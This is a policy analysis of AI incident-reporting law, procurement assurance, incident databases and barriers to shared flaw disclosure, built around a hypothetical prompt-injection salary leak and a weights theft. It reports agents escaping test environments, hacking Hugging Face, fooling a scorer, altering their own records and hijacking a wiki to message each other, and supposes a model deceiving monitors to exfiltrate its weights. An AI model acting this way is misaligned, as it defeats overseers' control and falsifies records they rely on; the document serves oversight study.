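Suppose an intruder uses a contractor's login to copy a leading model's weights to a server abroad, and nobody is hurt. The developer has signed the Code of Practice, so it would fill in the Commission's template for reporting serious incidents, which was published on 4 November 2025 according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The nine fields below follow the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and the entries are invented.

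| Field | What the developer might write |
|---|---|
| Start and end dates, or best estimates | 2 May to about 4 May |
| Harm, and who suffered it | No known injuries; the developer lost control of a secret model |
| Chain of events | The intruder stole a login, reached a storage server and copied the files |
| Model involved | Name and version |
| Available evidence | Login records, storage logs and network traffic for April and May |
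| Response | Cancelled the login; limited how much data can leave the server |
| Recommendations to the authorities | Warn other developers about the same contractor |
| Root cause analysis | The contractor's account had access it didn't need |
| Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | Two similar attempts in April |

The first seven fields go into the initial report, which for stolen weights is due within five days. The developer must mark anything it doesn't yet know as unknown. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a full report within 60 days of resolution. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that signatories must watch the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents they may have missed, and give users and other companies a way to report them.

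"Available evidence" is the most useful field for checking. Developers describe the evidence there rather than submit it, but the AI Office can use the description to learn which logs exist and what to request. If the developer later claimed that it had no storage logs for May, the first report would contradict it.

The root cause field fits a theft less well. It covers which of the model's outputs led to the incident and what inputs produced them, but a thief can copy files without the model outputting anything. The field would suit the salary leak much better, since an engineer would need the hostile email and the assistant's response.

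None of the nine fields covers a CVE identifier, a CWE code or outside confirmation that the repair worked. act legal also notes that the form has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is small, but anyone comparing several reports on one incident will probably want that field.

### The same two events under each law

| Law | Salary leak | Stolen weights, nobody hurt |
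|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Not reportable; an email assistant is unlikely to be high-risk | Probably not reportable |
| EU, Article 55 | Unclear, probably not; any duty falls on the model's provider | Reportable, within five days under the Code |
| California, SB 53 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not reportable | Not reportable |
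| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Probably reportable if the assistant comes with an installed app | Unclear; depends on whether the intruder exploited a flaw in a product |

The salary leak might still reach a regulator through data protection law. Under the EU's GDPR, the employer would normally have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the people on the payroll faced little risk. The assistant's developer would have to tell the employer, its customer, about the leak. So the regulator most likely to hear about the flaw specialises in personal data, and the report would come from the employer, which has never seen the assistant's logs.

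The treatment of stolen weights in the US is odder. If an intruder stole the most capable model in the world, the developer would not have to file an incident report with the three states until somebody was killed or injured, or the thief caused catastrophic damage. By then the developer might not know that the stolen copy was involved. A high threshold is defensible because it spares agencies with small staffs from hundreds of minor reports, but thefts of frontier weights are rare and serious, and the main reason to report them is to warn the authorities early.

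The whistleblower section of California's law uses a broader definition, which counts a theft of weights that results in death, injury, or property damage or loss. This definition affects which employees the law protects, because they must be responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, but it doesn't create a duty to report the theft. A security engineer who guards the weights may therefore be protected when warning the attorney general of a catastrophic danger, even if the company doesn't have to report the theft.

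The answer could also change if a model used deception to get past its developer's monitoring and copied its own weights to an outside server. The deception clause requires no injury, so all three states might require a report if the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. None of the statutes specifies how to measure that increase, and the developer is the first to judge whether it occurred.

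### Checking the developer's account

California's portal accepts incident reports from developers and the public, according to the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page from the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The state must review developers' reports and may review the public's. SB 53 gives Cal OES no specific power to inspect a model, demand its logs or run a test. A developer could meet the content requirements with a date, a sentence on why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and a yes or no about internal use. If the developer later learns the statement was wrong, it may file an amended report, but the law doesn't require it to.

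Large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, also send the states summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, usually every three months. For agents that break out during testing, these summaries could matter more than incident reports, because developers have to send them even if nothing has gone wrong. But they only summarize the developers' own assessments.

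New York may go further because its new office can adopt rules, and the statute lets it consider requiring information after a critical safety incident. For example, it could require a developer to send its test results 90 days after a repair. By contrast, DWT says California's agency has no broad rulemaking power.

The EU has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, obtain access to general-purpose models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If a provider reported that it had fixed a model's weakness to hostile emails, the Commission could in principle have the fix tested by sending the model such emails. Like any tester, it would need to use the right version of the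 model with its system instructions and run enough trials. For high-risk systems, national authorities will be able to see documentation and training data, and source code under stricter conditions.

Article 73 is the only one of the five duties that directly prohibits altering evidence. A provider must investigate a serious incident, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance would apply this to software updates, changed settings, overwritten training data and edited log files.

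This creates an awkward choice for the developer. If the email assistant were a high-risk system, the obvious response on the morning of the leak would be to stop it from sending attachments, but that would change the configuration of a component directly involved in the incident. The rule doesn't prohibit the change, and the developer could make it minutes after notifying the authority. It would also be sensible to save a copy of the old version, since an investigator will want to run the attack on it.

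The AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. For general-purpose models, signatories of the Code keep their incident documentation for at least five years. According to act legal, the Commission's reasoning is that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time anyone notices a serious incident. The state laws have no comparable rule for incident logs. They require developers to keep unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions, which is useful for checking a safety framework but wouldn't preserve a transcript.

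Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking.

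The auditor has to describe the method, the material reviewed, any significant failures to comply and the quality of the developer's internal controls. The states learn more from this than from an incident report. A lead auditor signs the result, and so has a personal reason to be careful.

The audit covers only the section of the law on safety frameworks, published reports and misleading statements, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor would probably look at the developer's process for identifying incidents, because the framework has to describe one, but wouldn't necessarily check whether a particular incident report was true. Regulators receive a redacted copy of the audit report, and the developer may keep the redactions even if they ask for access, so the auditor may see evidence that state officials don't.

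California, New York and Illinois all prohibit a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only large frontier developers face these penalties, and only the state attorney general can sue.

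Saying "This is fixed" in the salary case wouldn't break these rules, because one leaked file has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Ordinary consumer law against deceptive claims is more likely to apply. OpenAI's statement that its product safeguards make its models far less likely to attack infrastructure is closer to what the state rules cover. But an attorney general would need the experiments behind such a statement to show it was false, and the incident report wouldn't contain them.

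In the EU, a provider that gives the Commission incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

**Common categories.** None of the five duties requires developers to use CVE identifiers, CWE codes or any other shared taxonomy of flaws. The draft Article 73 guidance is meant to align with the OECD's framework "wherever possible". Illinois comes closest to requiring common data. Its law makes large developers publish their summaries of risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". The law doesn't name the format, so two developers could comply with files that no single program can compare. The requirement covers pre-release assessments but not incident reports.

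### What officials did about the 2026 incidents

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident did not trigger the law and that OpenAI itself disclosed the event. The Institute for Law & AI says it is "far from clear" whether the incident triggered the law.

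The Institute's view seems closer to the text of the law. Nobody died and there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage, so three of the four categories do not apply. The fourth, deception, requires no injury, and agents had tried to fool a scorer and altered some of their own records. OpenAI could reply that this happened during an evaluation, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. It is less clear whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it did, OpenAI would have had until about 4 August to report it, because it found the Hugging Face credentials on 20 July.

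The public can't tell whether OpenAI sent California a report anyway, because such reports are confidential. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its public monitor, classifies the event as an incident under a definition that has no 50-person or billion-dollar threshold.

OpenAI then asked California to toughen the law. Fortune (2026) reports that in the weeks after the attack, OpenAI also said its next model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for autonomous cyberattacks, and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI deserves credit for making both announcements voluntarily, but a regulator can't count on the next developer to do the same.

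The public may learn little even when someone alleges a violation. In an earlier dispute, in February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI said it had complied. The attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny that one existed.

OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Regnier said that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures, but he would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the duty to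 report without undue delay. The confirmation was about the wiki, so it doesn't establish whether or when OpenAI filed a report on Hugging Face.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission intends to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission had reportedly already asked them how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers testing before release. If they are right, the EU's strongest powers might not apply to that testing, where the best-documented incidents of 2026 began.

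California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. The lawsuit could produce evidence that regulators don't get under SB 53, because each side can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. That evidence might include the staff messages about the June alert, which the outside investigators did not examine. But lawsuits are slow, a settlement could end this one before much becomes public, and a court may seal sensitive material.

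Congress could change what regulators can see. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three main proposals, none of them law, each of which would create a federal regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could watch a test or an investigation as it happened. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, but the White House has pushed for federal rules that would. DWT notes that the New York and California laws could be prime targets for a federal challenge.

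## What buyers and the public can check

A law firm thinking of buying the email assistant can refuse to sign until it gets satisfactory answers, though it can't order the developer to hand over its logs, as some regulators can. The employee whose salary leaked can't do either and depends on whatever is already public.

### One purchase, document by document

Suppose the firm's security staff ask for everything a careful buyer would normally want. They might receive these documents.

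| Document | Who produces it | What it establishes | Would it reveal the salary leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security questionnaire | Developer | What the developer says about its defences | Only if the developer mentions it |
| Management certificate | Private certification body | The company has a process for managing AI risks | No |
| Audit report, such as a SOC 2 report | Independent accountant | Certain controls existed, or worked over a stated period | Only if one of them covered outgoing files |
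| Component inventory | Developer | What the developer says the product contains | No |
| List of known vulnerabilities | Developer or buyer | Which components have published flaws | Only if the leak has a public record |
| Exploitability statement | Developer | Whether the developer thinks each flaw affects the product | Only if the leak has a public record |
| Test results | Developer or outside tester | How certain attacks fared against one version | Yes, if the test included similar attacks |
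| Contract | Both sides | What the developer has promised | No, but it could oblige the developer to report leaks |

A common questionnaire makes suppliers easier to compare. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI-CAIQ alongside its AI Controls Matrix. The questionnaire has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). A developer can post its answers in the group's public STAR Registry without an outside audit, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* explains.

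The developer can also earn a badge if an automated tool validates its answers. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* presents the tool as a way to judge the quality of a completed questionnaire. The tool appears to assess only the developer's written answers, so a thorough description of a mail filter could presumably score well even if the filter let the stranger's message through. The answers are still useful because they commit the developer to specific claims. If the developer had answered that the assistant always asks before sending files outside the company, the leak would show that the answer was wrong.

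A component inventory, or bill of materials, lists the parts of a product. An AI bill of materials for the assistant should name the model and its version, the software libraries, the connection to the mail server and ideally the data used to train the model. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats for software inventories, both have fields for models and datasets. The firm can then use software to check each component against the CVE list.

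Many of the vulnerabilities the firm finds won't matter. For example, a library might have a bug in a function for reading old image files, but the assistant never calls that function. The developer can explain this in an exploitability statement, often called a VEX document, which marks each vulnerability as affecting the product, not affecting it, fixed or still under investigation. This could save the firm days of work, but "not affected" is the developer's own judgement, and the firm can rarely check it without the source code.

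The inventory, the vulnerability list and the exploitability statement could all be accurate and still miss the salary leak, because a flaw on the developer's own servers may never get a CVE identifier.

It is also hard for a buyer to tell whether an inventory is complete. The buyer can scan an installed program's files and compare them with the list, but for a hosted service it needs the developer or an auditor to do this. Even a measured percentage could mislead, since an inventory listing 199 of 200 components would be 99.5% complete even if the missing one were the model. The assistant's developer may also lack some details if it rents the model from a company that doesn't disclose the training data.

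Test results are the most direct evidence of how the assistant behaves under attack, provided they give the version, the attacks and the number of trials. The contract matters most for what happens after the purchase. The firm might ask for notice of any leak within 72 hours, a year's storage of the assistant's action logs, the model version in every log entry, and permission to repeat the hostile-email test after each major update. If it can get only one of these, log storage is probably the best choice, because the firm can't recreate logs that weren't kept. It may still be able to run a basic test on its own account, even if the contract doesn't provide for one.

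### What a certificate covers

Large developers increasingly offer buyers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all have one, according to the think tank CEPA. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certification bodies, rather than ISO, inspect the companies. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for these bodies since 2025.

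The email assistant's developer could have held a valid certificate when the leak happened. An auditor would have looked for evidence that the company assessed its risks and had a plan for handling problems, but wouldn't necessarily have sent the assistant a hostile email. The certificate is therefore weak evidence that a particular product resists a particular attack, though it has some value because a company with a working process is more likely to notice and investigate a leak.

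The firm should also check which parts of the company the certificate covers. CEPA notes that AWS, Google and Microsoft obtained certification for parts of their AI operations. The public registry entry may not show what is covered. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) names the standard, describes it in general terms and gives a date, 21 October 2025, but doesn't list the products covered or any audit findings. A buyer would have to ask Anthropic for the certificate and its scope.

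The AI Controls Matrix deals more directly with the product than ISO/IEC 42001 does. The Cloud Security Alliance describes ISO/IEC 42001 as showing that a management system exists, while the matrix adds security controls for AI and cloud services. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247 control objectives in 18 areas. At Level 2 of the STAR programme, outside assessors check a company against the matrix, often by extending its existing audit under ISO/IEC 42001 or another standard.

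The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) has the most useful guidance for checking a claim that a vulnerability has been fixed. The AI Controls Matrix (AICM) requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The guidelines recommend keeping evidence, such as logs and security settings, that is traceable to particular model versions. They also recommend a follow-up assessment after a repair, possibly with simulated attacks, and a record of test results from before and after the repair.

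A developer that followed this advice would have almost exactly what the law firm needs. But the before-and-after tests are only in the guidance. The control requires a corrective action plan and regular status reports, and it applies to problems that auditors find. A leak that a customer reported might never become an audit finding, so the firm should ask specifically for the test results.

Some newer schemes assess AI agents rather than a company's management. According to SecurityBrief UK, the STAR Registry now also shows whether a listed company holds AIUC-1 certification, for which a third party assesses the company's agents. Such an assessment sounds more relevant to the email assistant, but a buyer would still want to know which version the assessors examined and how hard they tried to break it.

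### What government buyers require

The US government buys enough software to make one set of security documents standard, but it has recently moved away from doing so. Federal agencies used to need producers of certain software to sign a form attesting to their secure development practices. The White House dropped that requirement in January 2026, as *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) explains. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Office of Management and Budget, 2026) makes each agency responsible for its own assurance. Agencies may still ask for the form or a component inventory, SecurityWeek reports, but they don't have to.

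The case for the change is reasonable. Suppliers filled in the old form themselves, so it was never strong evidence, and an agency that handles tax records may need different assurances from one that runs museums. But ten agencies can now collect ten different sets of documents about the same assistant, which makes the documents harder to compare.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the government, has separately proposed a clause for AI. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. In June GSA published a revised version for contractors that process government data with language models, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* by Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026). The clause was still a proposal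 on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a sellers' association, submitted its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft would give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix the problem before GSA could end the contract for cause, and would exempt trade secrets from the contractor's duty to provide documentation. The exemption could matter a lot for testing, because a developer might argue that the assistant's standing instructions are a trade secret, and an outside tester would need them to reproduce the leak exactly.

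| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Controls Matrix | US federal purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | How a company manages AI risks | Security and governance of AI services | Whatever each agency needs to assure itself about a product |
| Who checks | Private certification body | Nobody outside at Level 1; an assessor at Level 2 | The agency |
| Attack on the actual product | Not guaranteed | Recommended where relevant | Up to the agency |
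| What other buyers can see | Usually that a certificate exists | Registry entry, with answers if the developer posts them | Often little |

CEPA reports that European standards bodies published a quality-control standard for providers of high-risk AI in July 2026. Once the European Commission formally recognises it, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act. This standard also concerns how companies organise and document their work, and the email assistant is unlikely to count as high-risk.

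### What the public databases hold

The employee will probably never see the law firm's documents, but can search several public collections.

| Collection | Where entries come from | Size and date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Published reports that people submit or editors find | Incident numbers had reached 1828 by 16 November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | News articles, sorted by language models | About 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September 2026 |
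| AVID | Contributors, using research papers and the press | 53 entries on 25 June 2025 |
| MITRE case studies | Research papers and the press | 31 on 25 June 2025 |

Human editors at the AI Incident Database decide whether a published report qualifies, then add it to an existing incident or open a new one. They usually can't inspect the system involved, so many entry titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". An entry is good evidence that someone made an allegation in public, and readers can follow its links to judge how well supported the allegation is.

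Sometimes the sources leave out the fact a buyer would most want. In AI Incident Database entry 1828, AI agents run by a testing company attempted to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch's report doesn't name the models or their developers because Epoch hadn't verified which were involved, so nobody can use the entry to compare developers.

The totals also depend on what the editors look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents added from May to July. Judging by their titles, at least 15 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, who edits the database, had noticed AI-generated videos around an election there and searched back through the local press. Atherton explains that the 109 incidents added in the previous three months reflected similar searches of Balkan news. These searches improve the database, because international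 media had missed many of the cases, but they don't show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents.

Only 11 of the 148 are in the group for AI agents and cybersecurity, which is where the salary leak would probably go. One involves hidden instructions in a Brazilian court petition, apparently meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. Scams and impersonation account for 27. Many of those describe what criminals did with an AI tool, so they are little help in judging whether the tool itself was secure.

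When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the AI Incident Database, only 214 of its more than 750 incidents had labels from CSET's harm scheme, and 188 had labels from the scheme for technical causes. The database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes its tool for classifying incidents with language models, which was developed partly to cope with the growing number of incidents.

The OECD's monitor is almost entirely automatic. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

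1. A news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day supplies groups of articles about AI-related events.
2. A small language model discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which plausibly could.
3. The models classify the individual articles too, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another model writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three of the articles.
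5. That model also compares the event with the ten most similar ones in the monitor and merges any that match.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers far more news than human editors could, but it produces some odd entries, and the OECD doesn't independently verify the results. In mid-September, it listed a warning from China's spy chief and a UN official's call for regulation as hazards. It also had two entries dated 12 September that appear to describe the same story, in which the heads of AI companies called for slower development. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, so a long-running story can easily be counted several times.

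According to OECD (2025), the monitor showed about 17,629 results when its newest entry was from 14 September, but about 17,048 when the newest was from 16 September. The reason for the drop isn't clear. The total also includes warnings and speeches, so "17,000 AI incidents" overstates the number of incidents.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter count. It combines the OECD monitor with the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, using language models to remove hazards and merge duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents recorded from January 2016 to early September 2026, 6,129 of them from the OECD monitor alone.

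AVID and MITRE's collection are much smaller and more technical. MITRE describes attacks using the techniques in its ATLAS catalogue. The sizes in the table come from Bieringer and colleagues, who also assessed whether nine AI databases contained incidents that others could reproduce. Three did, but none of those three is in the table. A reader could learn from the table's four collections that an attack like the salary leak is possible, but would probably need another source to reproduce it.

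### Why counts can't rank developers

Counting reports instead of incidents is an easy mistake. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites a count of 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database in March 2026. That is about four reports per incident on average, but a dramatic failure at a famous company can attract dozens more articles than a similar failure at a small one.

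An accurate count of public incidents still doesn't show which developer is safer. If developers A and B have the same rate of incidents per user, but A has ten times as many users and its incidents are twice as likely to become public because it discloses more of them, the public record will show about twenty times as many incidents for A.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10 million | 1 million |
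| Incidents per million users each year | 10 | 10 |
| Actual incidents | 100 | 10 |
| Share that becomes public | 40% | 20% |
| Public incidents | 40 | 2 |
| Public incidents per million users | 4 | 2 |

If vendor A has ten times as many users as vendor B and publishes twice the share of its incidents, A will have 20 times as many public incidents even if the two products are equally safe. The totals would match only if B's product were 20 times as dangerous per user. Dividing by the number of users helps, but A still looks twice as bad because it is more open. A buyer who chose B on this basis would be rewarding it for disclosing less.

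Correcting the comparison properly would require knowing how much people use each product and what share of its incidents become public. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that usage data is missing or private for most types of AI harm. The share that becomes public is even harder to find, because outsiders have no list of the incidents that stayed secret.

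Press coverage distorts incident totals both upward and downward. As AI attracts more attention, journalists report more incidents, but they may lose interest in failures that have become routine, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues. For example, they may not cover the tenth assistant that leaks a salary file. The press also favours sudden, alarming events over slow harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its sources are mostly in English and that its totals count reported incidents rather than distinct failures.

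*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that the number of accounts a developer bans partly reflects how much it spends on detection. A developer that doubled its monitoring staff could report twice as many bans without its product becoming any more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues propose asking a much narrower question and tracking the answer over time. For the email assistant, the question might be what share of the sessions in which it read mail from a stranger led it to send out a private file each year. An analyst would estimate the number of these sessions and the number of leaks for two years, then compare how fast each grew. If leaks doubled while sessions tripled, the leak rate fell by a third. This works better than ranking developers because a bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out, though a change in the developer's disclosure policy would make the comparison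 unreliable.

Their own example shows how rough the estimates can be. They looked for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, each about one person, and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six were individual cases, three described safety tests and three covered broader patterns, including one based on OpenAI's figures about its users. Their estimate for the 12 entries was between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Entries rose sixfold while the estimated harm rose at least 5,000-fold, largely because a few entries covered so many people.

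### Company filings and state summaries

Companies listed on US stock exchanges must also use their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission to describe AI risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be liable for misleading statements. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the filings with 1,901 incidents to see whether each company had disclosed the type of risk involved.

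In half the cases, the company didn't disclose the relevant risk before or after the incident. Filings covered the risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. Language models did most of the classification, and their labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

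If the email assistant's developer were listed on a stock exchange, its filing would therefore have a good chance of mentioning the kind of risk behind the salary leak. Meta's January 2026 filing, for instance, mentions prompt injection as a possible problem with AI agents. But nearly half of the valid matches in the study depended on a general sentence about the company's AI, and only 1% of incidents led the company to add something specific to its next filing. An investor might learn that AI products can leak data, but the employee still wouldn't know whether the email assistant had stopped leaking it.

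State reporting laws won't fill much of this gap, because developers' incident reports are confidential. But from January 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

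Suppose the first summary lists two incidents in which models deceived their developers. The public would learn that such events happen and that developers report at least some of them, but not which models were involved or whether anyone had tested the repairs. Officials have a reason to keep the summary vague, because the law covers so few developers that even a small detail could identify one.

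A summary that lists no incidents might be more revealing. It would suggest that OpenAI hadn't reported the attack on Hugging Face under SB 53, that the state had decided the attack didn't qualify, or that officials hadn't finished reviewing it. Readers couldn't tell which, but journalists and legislators would have a specific question to ask.

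## Why developers have not adopted one format

If every developer published its flaws in the same format, the law firm could compare the email assistant with its competitors in an afternoon. Some of the developers' reasons for not doing this are better than others. A well-designed form would address a few of them, but the hardest ones to address are about lawsuits and money.

### What developers agree to count

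A common format needs some agreement on what belongs in it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the vulnerability disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, taken from product lists by the research company Gartner. They found no way to report a flaw to 96 of the vendors (36%), not even an email address. The other 168 offered anything from a contact address to a bug bounty, which pays people for valid reports. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. The version of the paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference keeps these main figures.

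Even vendors that mentioned a type of problem often disagreed about whether to accept reports of it.

| Type of problem | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small, and each row covers a different group of vendors. But the pattern makes sense, because vendors accept reports of problems that break a familiar security rule and are wary of reports about how a model behaves. The user might do better to report the salary leak as access to someone else's data than as a prompt injection, though it is both.

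Some of the vendors' reasons for excluding problems are legitimate. Google explains in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to prevent completely. Meta excludes problems that people can't reproduce consistently. Seven vendors described the supposed attack as expected behaviour, and eight wanted the security impact made clearer.

Different scopes make vulnerability counts nearly useless for comparing developers. Suppose two developers each receive 100 valid reports, of which 20 are about leaked data, 50 about jailbreaks and 30 about hallucinations. If one accepts all three types and the other accepts only data leaks, the first would count 100 vulnerabilities and the second 20. The gap would probably be wider in practice, since researchers who know a developer won't pay for jailbreaks have less reason to report them. A common form wouldn't help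 unless it also recorded which reports each developer rejected, and why.

A policy is also an imperfect guide to what a company does. The policy for the coding tool Cursor didn't mention AI vulnerabilities, yet its maker had fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run code. Piao and colleagues couldn't see the scope of private programmes, and their data ends in August 2025.

### Secret models and shared flaws

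A complete record of the salary leak would include the assistant's standing instructions and exact configuration, which the developer may regard as trade secrets. A trade secret generally loses its legal protection once it becomes public. Bieringer and colleagues suggest reproducing a flaw on a substitute model, but they point out that a close enough copy might leak the original's training data. They consider data easier to protect, using existing methods such as sharing a subset or generating artificial examples.

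Secrecy is a weaker argument against publishing the rest of the record. The developer could state the date, the affected product, what leaked and whether a fix exists without revealing anything about how the model works. Anthropic already publishes its models' standing instructions, so a competitor would have to explain why its own are more sensitive.

Responsibility for a flaw is hard to assign. If ten companies built assistants on the same model and all ten leaked files, each company could blame the model, and the model's developer could blame how the companies had used it. Bieringer and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to assume security is another team's job, and expect AI to make this worse. It may be impossible to prove whether a flaw came from the training data, a reused model or the surrounding code.

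The company that hears about a flaw first may also be badly prepared to handle it. Piao and colleagues found that 48% of companies that develop models mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies, compared with 18% of all the vendors. But a user who sees a leak will usually complain to the maker of the assistant, even if another company developed the model. Piao and colleagues recommend that such assistant makers either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which AI services they rely on.

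Ten records could each name the underlying model and link to the other nine, even while the companies argued about who was to blame and who should make the repair. From these records, the law firm would at least learn that an eleventh assistant might have the same problem.

### Lawsuits

McGregor thinks legal liability is a large part of why companies haven't shared incidents. To win damages, a person normally has to show that they suffered harm, and an incident report is a written account of harm that the other side in a lawsuit can often demand to see. If an engineer at the email developer wrote "we've known since May that strangers can do this", the employee's lawyer could use it as evidence that the developer knew about the problem.

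The risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and roughly 2,000 other lawsuits were waiting on the result. McGregor sees the verdict and several cases against AI companies as signs that courts are starting to treat software as a product that can be defective.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This advice is probably realistic and could make products safer. But it would do little to help anyone check a security claim, because the detailed accounts of incidents would stay inside the company.

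There are two decent replies to a developer that fears lawsuits. First, good records can also help a defendant by showing that it found the problem quickly and took reasonable steps. McGregor argues that incident reporting is the best way for companies to support their claim that their technology is getting safer. Second, a law can protect a report without hiding the facts. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an air crash can't be used as evidence in a claim for damages, but the facts its investigators collect can.

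A similar rule for AI would have to be narrow. A lawsuit may be the only way for the employee to see the assistant's logs, so complete immunity for anything a developer reports would do more harm than good.

### Competition law

Developers that share information privately also have to consider antitrust law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Gekker and colleagues list it among the legal barriers a sharing system would have to address.

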